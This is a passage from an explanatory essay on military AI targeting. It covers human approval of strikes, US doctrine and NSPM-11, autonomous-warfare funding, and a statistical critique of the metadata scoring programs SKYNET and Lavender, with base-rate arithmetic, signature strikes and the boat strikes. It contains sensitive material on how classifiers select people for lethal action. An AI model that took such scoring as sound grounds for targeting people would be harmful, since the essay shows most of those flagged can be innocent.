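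The number of targets is a separate problem, and mostly one of staffing. If software proposes 1,000 targets a day and an officer needs ten minutes to check each one, the checks take about 167 hours, or 21 officers working eight-hour shifts. A large military can supply that many. More staff would not give a ship under missile attack more time to respond, because physical limits leave it only seconds.

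At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI may propose targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A paper from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, a research centre at the US National Defense University, describes how errors could spread when a system acts on data it has produced. A false identification might become a reason for a second attack, and the other side's response to that attack might seem to confirm the identification.

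*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists poor reliability in unfamiliar surroundings and unanticipated escalation among the risks. If two armies both let machines respond immediately, a mistaken shot could draw return fire before either government knows about the mistake. Requiring human approval at least gives someone a chance to check for a mistake before firing back.

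These arguments concern what could happen, and there is little evidence yet about how often it would. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, makes the more modest argument that even under tight rules, people who work alongside much faster machines may end up letting the technology drive their decisions. An army could then lose much of the value of human approval while still requiring it.

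### Too few operators

According to CSIS, a single strike by a first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies by watching its camera feed, takes three to six people. Each drone in the mission has a pilot. Another person monitors the sensors and watches for jamming, an engineer prepares the explosive, and a commander decides whether to attack. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, and drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides.

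Only the commander in that list approves the attack, so removing approval would save little labour, while automating the flying would save much more. Swarmer's software cut the operators needed for one kind of mission from nine to three, according to Firstpost, and one of the three still ordered the strikes. This is the most useful evidence against the manpower argument, because it shows an army using two-thirds fewer people while keeping human approval.

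Human approval of each target may be too slow for large swarms. If an operator takes 20 seconds to approve each target, three targets take a minute and 25 take more than eight minutes. Some of the later targets may have moved by then. The operator could approve them as a group, but only if they visibly belong together, as with a column of tanks on a road.

CSIS also points to the rescue of two American airmen after Iran shot down their F-15E on 2 April 2026. The rescue took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel. This is a strong argument for using uncrewed aircraft, but it has no bearing on whether a human should approve their attacks, because a pilot flying a drone from a distant base is as safe from capture as the programmer of a drone that needs no pilot.

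### The April targeting doctrine

In early April 2026 President Trump told Time magazine that a human would always make lethal decisions. "I wouldn't allow AI to do it," he said, as Good Morning America (2026) later reported. The same month, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the guidance on how American forces find, choose and attack targets. The Pentagon has not published the text, and public knowledge of it comes largely from a Bloomberg report of 25 June.

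In *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, an article on a software company's blog, Wondrasek (2026) quotes the doctrine's prediction that today's systems with a human in the loop will develop into "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Wondrasek concludes that this ends the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger.

The phrase does not go that far by itself, because an "action" could be launching a missile, but it could also be sending a surveillance drone to look at a building or adding that building to a list for an officer to review. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), a French-language summary of Bloomberg's report, describes AI starting certain steps of the process under a human supervisor. It also reports that a defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets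 autonomously. That statement is about the tools in use now, but the disputed phrase is about future ones.

Wondrasek also reports that the doctrine warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and acknowledges that AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, but offers no ethical guidelines for resolving them. Outsiders can safely conclude only that American planners now expect a human on the loop for some steps where they used to expect one in the loop. Whether firing is one of those steps depends on text the Pentagon has not released. The doctrine would not exempt a new autonomous weapon from the senior review in Directive 3000.09.

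### NSPM-11 and the missing directive

Trump ordered a revision of that directive on 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum gave the defence secretary 90 days to revise it, a deadline that passed on 3 September, and requires a review every year. It does not specify whether to loosen or tighten the rules for autonomous weapons.

The policy behind the order requires national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to make sure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed." A supervisor on the loop would satisfy that definition. A drone that searches for targets without a communications link would seem to fail it, because nobody can monitor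 the drone in flight, unless correcting the software before the next launch counts as corrective action. A serious revision of the directive would have to settle whether such a drone counts as controllable.

The memorandum also seems to respond to the Anthropic dispute. It requires the government to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change one without federal knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

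Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week later, warning that a hurried revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an enemy could try to trick a hastily built weapon into causing an accident that kills citizens of an allied country, whose government might then close a base that American forces depend on. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June, including whether the group that buys the Pentagon's drones has any staff working on civilian harm. He had received no reply when he spoke to NOTUS the following week.

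Horowitz, whose office wrote the 2023 text, told NOTUS that he was not very worried, because he trusts the military to put reliability first. Soldiers have strong reasons to avoid a weapon that might attack them, but they had the same reasons before the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, and known faults in friend-or-foe identification went unfixed.

No published revision had appeared in news coverage by early December, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or finished the directive without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The 2023 directive is therefore the latest publicly known version, and claims that the United States has already loosened its rules on autonomous weapons go beyond the evidence.

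### A new command and $54 billion

Funding for autonomous weapons has grown faster than the rules governing them. The Pentagon set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with $225 million. According to CSIS, it asked Congress for about $54 billion for fiscal year 2027, 240 times as much. Williams (2026) reports in *Under new management* that Hegseth also ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems in the summer of 2026, who would report directly to the Pentagon's leadership.

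On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under an officer of four-star rank, the highest now in use. According to Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, it is meant to fix a purchasing system that cannot keep pace with technology. The command does not yet exist. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November set a deadline of 7 January for sending Trump a choice of commander and a date of 1 October 2027 for the command to start work. A full command needs a law from Congress. Without one, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo.

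Despite the name, the command's approved mission is mainly to build large numbers of cheap uncrewed weapons and win "the cost exchange", meaning the enemy spends more to stop a drone than the drone cost. None of the passages Vincent quotes from the memo is about removing human approval, and the $54 billion request is for drones and software, not specifically for weapons that choose their own targets.

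It could still create pressure in that direction. With a tenth of the money, the Pentagon could buy 540,000 drones at $10,000 each. The American armed forces have about 1.3 million people on active duty, too few to give each drone even the smallest crew CSIS describes. Most of those drones would be in storage at any given time, and swarm software would reduce the number of operators needed for the rest. But a commander who has far more drones than operators will find it harder to require a person to approve every attack.

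### Russia, China and Israel

Russia has argued for years in UN talks that the existing law of war is enough, and that each state should decide for itself how to keep its weapons under human control. Under that position, Russia could use the V2U as a searching drone without breaking any promise. The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution still apply to Russia, so CSIS overstates the legal position when it describes Russian developers as free of the ethical and regulatory limits that bind Western ones.

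China's policy sounds stricter, but the ban it proposed would cover hardly any weapons. In 2018 its diplomats called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Under China's position paper that year, a weapon would count only if it was lethal, operated without human control for its entire mission, could not be stopped, killed indiscriminately and learned in ways that exceeded human expectations. A drone that hunts people would fall outside this definition if someone could switch it off. China later divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones, which could allow most of what its armed forces might want to build.

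Israel opposes a new treaty and has argued that autonomy could make attacks more precise and spare civilians. Its diplomats have said that human judgment will be part of any autonomous weapon from design to use. Like the American standard, this does not require a person to approve each attack, and Israel's radar-hunting Harpy already works without it.

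## Scoring people from phone records, and how many of those flagged are innocent

Unlike the radars that the Harpy attacks, members of al-Qaeda give off no distinctive signal, so intelligence agencies have searched for them through metadata. Metadata records who contacted whom, when, from where and on which device, but not what was said. The best-documented search of this kind is SKYNET, a program of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked two presentations about it.

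The NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a set of slides about an experiment rather than a finished system, is the more useful of the two. The software is now old, but the slides give error rates, which agencies seldom publish. The arithmetic based on those rates applies to any program that searches a whole population for a few people.

### Phones that behave like a courier's

Al-Qaeda's leaders avoided phones and sent messages by courier, so finding a courier could lead to a leader. The CIA found Osama bin Laden's hiding place by tracking a courier, partly through calling patterns, according to The Intercept (2015). In that case the agency started with a man it already suspected. SKYNET's analysts searched much more broadly, looking for any phones that "behave similarly" to those of a handful of known couriers. They scanned about 55 million phones, every one seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan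 or Afghanistan, rather than following calls outward from the known phones.

For each phone they calculated 80 features, numbers that summarise how its user travels and calls. One was the number of different cell towers the phone had used, because the couriers travelled more than most Pakistanis. A second NSA presentation, which The Intercept published as *SKYNET* (2015), lists behaviour that analysts thought suspicious, such as only receiving calls, often swapping SIM cards or handsets, often switching the phone off, and making overnight trips. Analysts could also search for people who had gone from Peshawar to Lahore and back in the past month, and see whom they called on arrival.

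All of this has innocent explanations. Peshawar and Lahore are provincial capitals, and people travel between them for work, weddings and hospital appointments. In Pakistan the caller pays, so someone short of money may mostly receive calls. No single feature could separate couriers from everyone else, but the analysts hoped a combination would.

To combine them, they needed a classifier, a program that assigns a person or object to a category, usually by comparing a score with a threshold. They first averaged the known couriers' features and scored each phone by how close its features were to that average. This worked badly. The program could find half of the couriers only by also flagging 20 per cent of the other phones, or 43 per cent in another version. Choosing phones at random would have flagged 50 per cent.

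They did much better with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. The first might be whether a phone used more than 30 towers in a week, and the next whether it made fewer than two calls a day, until the answers lead to a classification. The program chooses the questions that best separate the example couriers from the other examples. A single tree tends to fit chance patterns in its examples, so the program builds many trees from different random parts of the data and counts their votes. If 430 of 500 trees vote "courier", the phone scores 0.86. The score is only the share of trees that agreed, and does not mean the phone's owner has an 86 per cent chance of being a courier.

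Someone then has to choose the threshold, and a lower one finds more couriers but also flags more innocent people. *Would you mind being watched by machines?* (2025) argues that a search for very rare but dangerous people must above all avoid missing them, so it will flag many innocent people and need a second step to narrow the list. The NSA analysts reported their results at a stricter threshold, which missed half of the known couriers. At that threshold, the forest wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of people who were not couriers. This false positive rate fell to 0.008 per cent when the analysts added more example phones to the training data.

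### Ahmad Zaidan

The analysts then ran the program on all 55 million phones. According to the NSA slides, the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slides do not rank him first in the whole country, although some retellings do. His slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and also notes that he "works for Al Jazeera".

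Zaidan had interviewed bin Laden several times and had received his taped messages for broadcast. He told The Intercept that he was "absolutely" not a member of either group. The slide gives no evidence for the labels, but it includes a number from an American terrorist watch list, so officials had probably suspected him before SKYNET scored his phone. Letters found in bin Laden's house suggest that al-Qaeda treated him as a journalist. In one, bin Laden discussed a documentary Zaidan was planning and told his deputies not to let Zaidan interview the family.

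The Committee to Protect Journalists, a press-freedom organisation, pointed out that reporters in Pakistan "routinely interview Taliban and other militant groups" (CPJ 2015). A reporter who does this will travel to the same places as couriers and may call some of the same people. If Zaidan was only doing his job, the program measured his phone's activity correctly but analysts drew the wrong conclusion from it.

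Zaidan became media adviser to Syria's president in August 2025. According to Jordan Daily, analysts saw the appointment as a possible opening to the Muslim Brotherhood, or at least to one of its former figures. This gives some support to the slide's second label, but it is not evidence that he belonged to al-Qaeda or carried its messages.

### How many of the flagged phones belong to couriers?

A false positive rate of 0.008 per cent sounds tiny, since it means wrongly flagging one innocent person in 12,500. But 0.008 per cent of 55 million is 4,400 people, and 0.18 per cent is 99,000. (This treats each phone as one person, which is itself a simplification.)

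An analyst looking at a flagged phone needs to know the precision, which is the share of flagged people who really belong to the category:

precision = couriers found ÷ (couriers found + innocent people flagged)

The same calculation works with rates. Let *b* be the base rate, the share of the whole population who really are couriers. Let *s* be the share of couriers the program finds, and *f* the false positive rate. Then:

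precision = (*b* × *s*) ÷ (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Suppose that 100 of the 55 million phones belong to couriers and the program finds half of them. It flags 50 couriers and 4,400 innocent people, so its precision is 50 ÷ 4,450, or about 1 courier in every 90 people flagged. With 1,000 couriers and the same error rates, it finds 500 and its precision rises to about 1 in 10.

| Real couriers in 55 million | Couriers found | Precision at a 0.008% false positive rate | Precision at a 0.18% false positive rate |
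|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 1 in 90 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 200 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 21 |

Nobody outside the NSA knows which row is closest to the truth, and the NSA may not have known either. Ten thousand messengers seems far too many for a small group in hiding. In the other two rows, most flagged people are innocent even at the lower error rate.

Patriot's false alarms over Iraq had the same cause, since friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to one. With 100 couriers, other phones outnumber the couriers' phones by 550,000 to one. For half of the flagged people to be couriers, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 1.1 million, nearly 90 times lower than the best rate on the slides.

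The false positive rate, which is the share of innocent people who are flagged, is easily confused with the share of flagged people who are innocent. With 100 couriers, an official could truthfully report that the program wrongly flags only 0.008 per cent of innocent people, even though 99 per cent of those it flags are innocent. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) warns that the term "false positive" is ambiguous and causes such misunderstandings. The study estimates that its respondents would accept a false positive rate of 12.7 per cent in the screening of air travellers, which would require about 140,000 manual checks a day across the European Union. They were judging a system whose mistakes lead to a manual check, and the same rate would be absurd for one whose mistakes lead to a missile strike.

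### Can a stricter threshold fix it?

A program can flag fewer innocent people by requiring phones to match on more suspicious traits. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models this by assuming that innocent people match by chance. If there are 80 traits and an innocent person has a 5 per cent chance of showing each one, the average innocent person shows four. In this model, about one innocent person in 13,000 shows 14 or more, which comes to 4,200 people in a population of 55 million. If the program requires 18 matches instead, it flags about 14 innocent people.

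But the stricter rule also misses more of the real couriers, so precision may improve slowly or level off at thresholds where the search still finds enough of them to be useful. The model also assumes that the traits are independent, and they aren't. A lorry driver who spends his week on the road will use many towers, sleep away from home and visit several cities, so his job alone produces several matches. Many more people like him will score above 18 matches than the model predicts.

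Narrowing the population works better. Suppose analysts have good reason to think 10 of 10,000 particular phones belong to couriers. At a 0.008 per cent false positive rate, the program would find five couriers and flag about one innocent person. This is closer to how the CIA found bin Laden's courier. But the error rate would probably be higher in such a group, because the people around a courier resemble him more than a random Pakistani does. If it rose to 1 per cent, the program would flag about 100 innocent people and the same five couriers.

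A second, independent check would help for the same reason. If it recognised 90 per cent of the 50 couriers and cleared 99 per cent of the 4,400 innocent people from before, 45 couriers and 44 innocent people would remain. That big improvement is the best defence of a program like SKYNET, since investigators can use even a list that is 99 per cent wrong to decide where to look. But about half of the remaining people would still be innocent, and the calculation holds only if the second check uses different evidence, because an analyst who looks again at the same travel records is likely to make the same mistake.

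### Seven known couriers

Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, thinks nobody should take the NSA's error rates at face value, as all of these figures do. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* reported his objection that there are "very few 'known terrorists' to use to train and test the model". He added that the results would be worthless if the analysts had tested the program on the same records they used to train it. The usual practice is to keep some records out of the training and test on those. Without that step, he said, the assessment would be "ridiculously optimistic", according to the fuller quotation in Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet*.

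According to the NSA slides, the analysts did take that step with the couriers, for whom they had seven pairs of phone number and SIM card. They held out each pair in turn, trained the program on the other six and 100,000 randomly chosen phones, and checked whether it could find the missing one. It is less clear whether they also held out some of the ordinary phones. If they measured false alarms on the same 100,000 phones used in training, the program may have learned to reject those specific phones, and it would do worse on the rest of the country.

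Ball's point about the small number of examples is more damaging. Half of seven pairs means three or four. Even if the seven were a random sample of all couriers, finding four of them would be statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 18 to 90 per cent. But they were not a random sample, because the NSA had already found them. They may have worked for the same leaders and used the same roads. If so, the seventh would be easy to recognise from the other six, and finding him would be little evidence that the program could find a courier in another network. If one man owned two of the phones, the program could have found one by learning from the other.

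The false positive rate of 0.008 per cent is also uncertain, because it represents only eight phones in a test of 100,000. From sampling error alone, the true number of innocent people flagged in Pakistan could be anywhere between roughly 1,900 and 8,700.

The analysts were also confident because the NSA was already monitoring 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones. They expected a random 500 to include 0.64, so the program did about 33 times better than chance. This is evidence that it found people the NSA was interested in, but many of them may not have been couriers. The expected figure implies that the NSA was already monitoring about one Pakistani phone in 780. If that rate held for all 55 million, the NSA was monitoring about 70,000 phones, and there were surely fewer couriers than that. The visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's own intelligence service, according to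 The Intercept. The other 479 phones could have belonged to undiscovered couriers or to innocent travellers, and the slides don't show which.

### Did the scores lead to strikes?

The journalist Martin Robbins, writing in the Guardian, replied to Ball and others that there was no evidence that the scores had led directly to strikes. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* recounts the exchange and agrees with Robbins on this point, arguing that programs like SKYNET were much more likely to be one of several sources that analysts and commanders used.

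The evidence supports him. In the second presentation that The Intercept published, the courier model is one item in a long list of tools, and a "human in the loop" evaluates and prioritises the travel reports, which is different from approving an attack. The numbers also don't fit an automatic link between being flagged and being killed. Popular Science put the number of people killed by American drone strikes in Pakistan since 2004 at 3,994, far below the 99,000 whom the program would have flagged at its higher error rate. The similarity to the 4,400 flagged at the lower rate is a coincidence, because the strikes peaked in 2010, two years before the date on the slides. Zaidan later sued, arguing that his SKYNET score had put him on an American kill list. In 2018 a federal judge dismissed his claim as speculation, since he had not alleged that the United States had targeted anyone on SKYNET's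 list.

Nobody has shown that anyone was killed because of a SKYNET score, partly because of secrecy. The NSA refused to tell The Intercept how it used the information. Articles that multiplied the error rate by the population and called the result a death toll were wrong.

Ball and Robbins can both be right, because Ball questions the reliability of the scores and Robbins's reply concerns what officials did with them. An unreliable score does little harm if it only prompts someone to look further, but a great deal if people treat it as a finding. The reliability of such scores matters whatever officials did with SKYNET's. American strikes have used phone data in other ways, and the Israeli military has used a program called Lavender to score people in Gaza as suspected militants.

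### Errors that more data will not remove

Since 2012, agencies have gained much better software and far more data, which should reduce the accidental errors. Several other kinds of error come from the nature of phone records and are harder to remove.

**Phone records don't reliably identify who was using a phone.** Families share handsets, and people lend them, sell them and register SIM cards for relatives. The record shows that a device connected to a tower, which in the countryside may serve several villages. If a man borrows his brother's phone for a trip to Lahore, the program adds the trip to the brother's score. One courier may use four phones and look like four people who each travel very little.

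**The labels are guesses.** A classifier learns from examples that people have already sorted, and it copies any mistakes in the sorting. The analysts assumed that all 100,000 random phones belonged to innocent people, which was reasonable, since even with 1,000 couriers in the country only about two would have been among them. The extra courier examples were much less reliable. According to the NSA slides, the analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", took out the mobile numbers and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. A number could appear in such a report because it belonged to a courier's cousin, or to someone investigators had cleared. By keeping only the phones whose travel already looked suspicious, the analysts trained the program on their own idea of how a courier moves. Adding these phones produced the drop from 0.18 to 0.008 per cent.

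A program trained on last year's phone records can misjudge people whose behaviour has changed. In 2010 Bin Laden suspected that journalists might be under surveillance without knowing it, and warned that someone could hide a tracking chip in their belongings. A courier with similar worries can leave his phone at home, so that its records show no travel. Innocent people's routines change too. A flood, a new job or a sick parent can send someone back and forth along a road he seldom used before, and the program may flag him as suspicious.

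**Some innocent people resemble couriers all the time.** They include Zaidan, drivers, traders, aid workers, and the relatives and doctors of militants. Running the program again next month will not clear them, because they will still be doing the same work. Their risk of being falsely flagged is therefore much higher than the average of one in 12,500, while the risk for a shopkeeper who never leaves town is much lower.

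**One mistake can lead to others.** The second presentation treats a traveller as more suspicious if his phone is "one or two hops" from that of another suspect, meaning he has called the suspect or someone the suspect has called. If each person calls 100 others, up to about 10,000 people are within two hops of a suspect. Analysts also looked for "sidekicks", pairs who travel together to the same city, but two strangers on the same bus can look like a pair. The analysts then repeated the procedure with the new phones it found, so wrongly flagging one man could make his friends look more suspicious.

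Even a program that detected couriers perfectly would not identify lawful targets. According to an article in Just Security, belonging to a suspect network is not enough to make someone targetable. Under the law of war, that usually depends on what the person does. The article warns that reliance on metadata could gradually replace this test with one based on whom a person knows. Civilians would then find it harder to protect themselves, because they cannot know which ordinary trips and calls might make them look like fighters.

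### Why a missile is easier to recognise

A missile's behaviour is much harder to disguise than a person's. A missile has to fly fast and toward its target to do any damage, whereas a courier can do his job while behaving exactly like a cloth merchant.

Engineers can also test a missile detector by firing practice missiles and recording thousands of airliners, because they know what each object was. The NSA could not produce more couriers to test its program on, and it often had no way to find out whether a flagged man had been innocent. Analysts could therefore repeat the same mistake for years and count each new flag as a success.

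Scoring has one advantage over missile defence on a ship, which is that there is more time to check the result. Analysts can spend weeks on a flagged phone, looking for evidence from sources other than phone records. An agency that acts on a score without checking it therefore can't claim, as a ship's crew can, that it had no time.

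## From a flagged phone to a strike

An intelligence agency that has flagged a phone can act on it in four very different ways. It can open an inquiry into the owner, or put his name on a list of people its government is willing to kill. If he is already on such a list, it can use the phone to find him. It can also help the armed forces attack an unidentified person because he behaves as militants do.

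Each use depends on a different fact, so each can go wrong in its own way.

| Use of the data | What officials must be right about | Best-documented example |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an inquiry | Very little, if someone checks further | NSA searches of Americans' phone records |
| Listing a person who may be killed | That he is a lawful target | Israel's Lavender, according to officers who used it |
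| Locating a known person | That he is the one with the phone | American strikes in Yemen and Somalia |
| Striking an unknown person | That the pattern means what they think it means | American signature strikes in Pakistan and Yemen |

### "We kill people based on metadata"

In an April 2014 debate at Johns Hopkins University, the law professor David Cole quoted a former NSA lawyer's view that metadata "absolutely tells you everything about somebody's life", according to Just Security's *Video Clip of Former Director of NSA and CIA*. His opponent, Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA from 1999 to 2005 and then the CIA until 2009, agreed. "We kill people based on metadata," he said, and immediately added, "But that's not what we do with this metadata."

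Hayden apparently used "this metadata" to mean the records of Americans' calls that the NSA had been collecting since 2001, as ABC News' *Ex-NSA Chief* (2014) explains. He said that analysts could look up a number connected to a terrorist to find new leads, which amounts to opening an inquiry, but could not use the records to map anyone's social life. Quoting only his first sentence can make it sound as if the government killed people based on its domestic phone records, which he denied.

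But his qualification gives no assurance to people outside the United States. He also did not say whether "based on" meant that officials used metadata to decide whom to kill, or only to find someone they had already decided to kill.

### Locating a known person

Most of the detailed evidence is about finding people. The Intercept (2014) interviewed an anonymous former drone operator from the Joint Special Operations Command, which carries out the American military's most secret raids and strikes. By May 2013, he said, President Obama had approved attacks on 16 people in Yemen and five in Somalia. Each approval lasted 60 days. A device on a drone then searched for the SIM card or handset the person was believed to use, and could locate it to within about 30 feet.

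Locating a phone to within thirty feet is enough to pick out a house, but not a person inside it. "We're not going after people – we're going after their phones," the operator said. He said some Taliban leaders took advantage of this by putting their SIM cards in a bag at meetings and handing them out at random. Other targets, unaware of the tracking, lent their phones to friends or children.

He was also adamant that the method had killed real terrorists and people who helped plant bombs. He was certain that it had killed innocent people too, but gave no figure. NSA documents leaked by Snowden support his description of the technology, though they don't show how often it led to the wrong person.

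A White House spokesperson told The Intercept that "our assessments are not based on a single piece of information." The operator agreed that a strike needed at least two sources of intelligence, but said both often relied on the NSA. In Yemen, the two sources were usually the phone's location and drone video. Video can show that a man is where the phone is, and sometimes that he has the right build or walk. If his face and build are unfamiliar, the video adds little evidence of who he is.

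A leaked Pentagon study supports the operator's account of Yemen and Somalia. According to The Intercept's *Firing Blind*, the study covered January 2011 to summer 2012 and found that intercepted signals supplied more than half of the intelligence on targets, although it rated them as an inferior source. Analysts had about 8,900 cellphone data reports a month for Afghanistan, but 160 for Somalia and 50 for Yemen. The study aimed to win more drones and bases, so the military had a reason to stress these shortages, but it was also describing the evidence behind its own strikes.

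Three-quarters of operations in the region were strikes rather than captures, and after a strike there was usually nobody on the ground to search the body or question survivors. Drones stayed overhead to film the result and check whether the phone had gone dead. A dead phone showed that the missile had hit the phone, but not who had been carrying it. Michael Flynn, who led the Pentagon's intelligence agency from 2012 to 2014, told The Intercept that other sources must confirm the person is there before a strike, because "what you really intercepted was the phone."

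### Signature strikes

A signature strike is an attack on unidentified people chosen for their pattern of behaviour. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller contrasts it with a "personality" strike on a known individual. In a lecture reported by UCLA, he said signature strikes made up the overwhelming majority of American drone attacks. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* says only that they reportedly may have been the majority. Officials have not published a count that would settle the question.

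Obama let the practice continue in Pakistan and authorised it in Yemen in April 2012, according to Geographical Imaginations (2012), a geographer's blog. Mother Jones (2015) reported that his administration acknowledged some of the attacks in Yemen, calling them "terror attack disruption strikes".

The pattern that prompts a signature strike need not come from phones. It might be armed men loading a truck outside a suspected training camp. Geographical Imaginations describes long video surveillance and software that traces people's movements and contacts. Signature strikes therefore show that the United States killed people for how they behaved, but not that it killed them because a program had scored their phone records. As with phone records, innocent people can show the same pattern, since in places where many men carry rifles, a truck full of armed men could be on its way to a wedding.

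In May 2013 Obama announced that officials must have "near certainty" that a strike would not kill or injure civilians. But the CIA continued to launch strikes based on intelligence that terrorists were present, without proof of who they were, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Deaths of 2 Western hostages won’t end U.S. drone strikes* (2015).

One such attack, in January 2015, hit an al-Qaeda compound near the Afghanistan-Pakistan border and killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* said, "We had no reason to believe either hostage was present." The administration also said that it had targeted the compound, not particular people inside. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Sorry for killing your son, CIA tells drone strike victim’s family* (2016) points out that this suggests a signature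 strike. The United States later paid Lo Porto's family about €1.2 million, but the family's lawyer said Lo Porto's mother cared more about learning the truth than about the money.

The intelligence was apparently right about the compound but wrong about who was in it. Captors keep hostages out of sight, so even weeks of aerial surveillance might reveal no sign of them. Near certainty that no civilians are present requires evidence of their absence, not just a failure to see them.

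### The boat strikes

Since September 2025 the American military has attacked boats it accuses of carrying drugs in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. By mid-December 2025 it had killed at least 95 people in 25 known strikes, according to Michigan Public (2025). President Trump says the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels.

After a briefing that autumn, Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said officials had told lawmakers that they "do not need to positively identify individuals on the vessel". They needed only to show a connection to one of the gangs, which could be as much as "three hops away", according to The Week's *Pentagon unable to name boat strike casualties*.

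Jacobs did not explain what counted as a hop. If a hop means a phone contact and each person has 100 contacts, up to a million people are within three hops of a single gang member. But officials may have meant something narrower, such as a working relationship. A sailor who works for a smuggler who answers to a gang leader would then be two hops from the leader.

In December, however, the Pentagon's press secretary, Kingsley Wilson, said intelligence had confirmed that "every single person" hit so far was a "narcoterrorist" (The Intercept, 2025). Wilson and Jacobs can both be right if the intelligence confirmed a link to a gang without establishing anyone's name. In that case, the strength of her assurance depends on how weak a link officials were willing to accept.

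There is little public evidence about how the military chose the boats, and PBS notes that the administration has offered little public evidence for its claims. For one strike in December 2025, the military cited intelligence that the boat was carrying drugs along a known smuggling route, according to DW. That doesn't show what each person aboard was doing there. For the first strike, briefers showed lawmakers intercepted conversations between the people targeted, according to a source quoted by KION, a California television station. Conversations are content rather than metadata, and they could be much better evidence than a route.

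These attacks resemble signature strikes, because officials accepted that they might not know whom they were killing. No published evidence shows that a program scored the crews' phones. A more basic dispute is whether an armed conflict exists. If it doesn't, even a correctly identified smuggler is a criminal suspect, and the military cannot lawfully kill him just for belonging to a gang.

### Lavender

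The best evidence that a military used scores to decide whom to kill comes from Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (April 2024), a joint investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call, quoted six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with such scoring systems during the war. Both outlets are strongly critical of the Israeli military.

According to the officers, Lavender drew on mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Like SKYNET, it learned from known examples and looked for similar people.

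In a 2023 presentation, the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the NSA, explained the workings of a tool that Human Rights Watch (2024) believes was Lavender or something closely related. The tool uses positive-unlabelled learning, which starts with a group of suspected militants and a much larger group of people whom nobody has sorted. Human Rights Watch says that this involves a lot of guesswork. The method can work well if the first group is labelled correctly, but one officer said that the training data included civil defence workers, in which case the program would have treated a rescue worker's calls as typical of a militant.

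Lavender's exact inputs are secret. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who later commanded Unit 8200, describes a similar "target machine" and suspicious features such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses. If Lavender used changes of phone or address, they would have become much less informative once the war began, because bombing and evacuation orders forced most people in Gaza to move, and many lost or swapped their phones.

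The threshold for becoming a target could change. "B.", a senior officer, said that commanders kept demanding more targets, and that on days without any, "we attacked at a lower threshold." At its peak, the system marked about 37,000 people. B. said the list included police officers and civil defence staff when the definition of a Hamas operative was broad.

#### The 10 per cent error

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They judged 90 per cent to be affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved general use of Lavender's list.

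The 90 per cent figure measures precision, so it already reflects how rare militants are in the population. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it. Allowing for chance in a sample of 300, the true precision would probably be between 87 and 93 per cent.

The bigger uncertainty is what the staff counted as correct. Hamas was also Gaza's government, so someone affiliated with it could be a clerk. If the staff used the same loose definition as the training data, they would have counted its mistakes as correct. The result also applies only to the threshold in force at the time, and a lower threshold would include more doubtful cases.

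After the sample, officers no longer had to examine why Lavender had marked someone. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to check that it was a man, since the armed wings had no women. This check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male teacher or ambulance driver.

The figure of 37,000 is also not a death toll, and it is unclear how many of those people the army attacked. The officers' accounts are hard to reconcile. One said that mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. But the army approved Lavender's list about two weeks into the war, and another officer said that the army added tens of thousands of people for tracking some weeks after that.

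### "Where's Daddy?"

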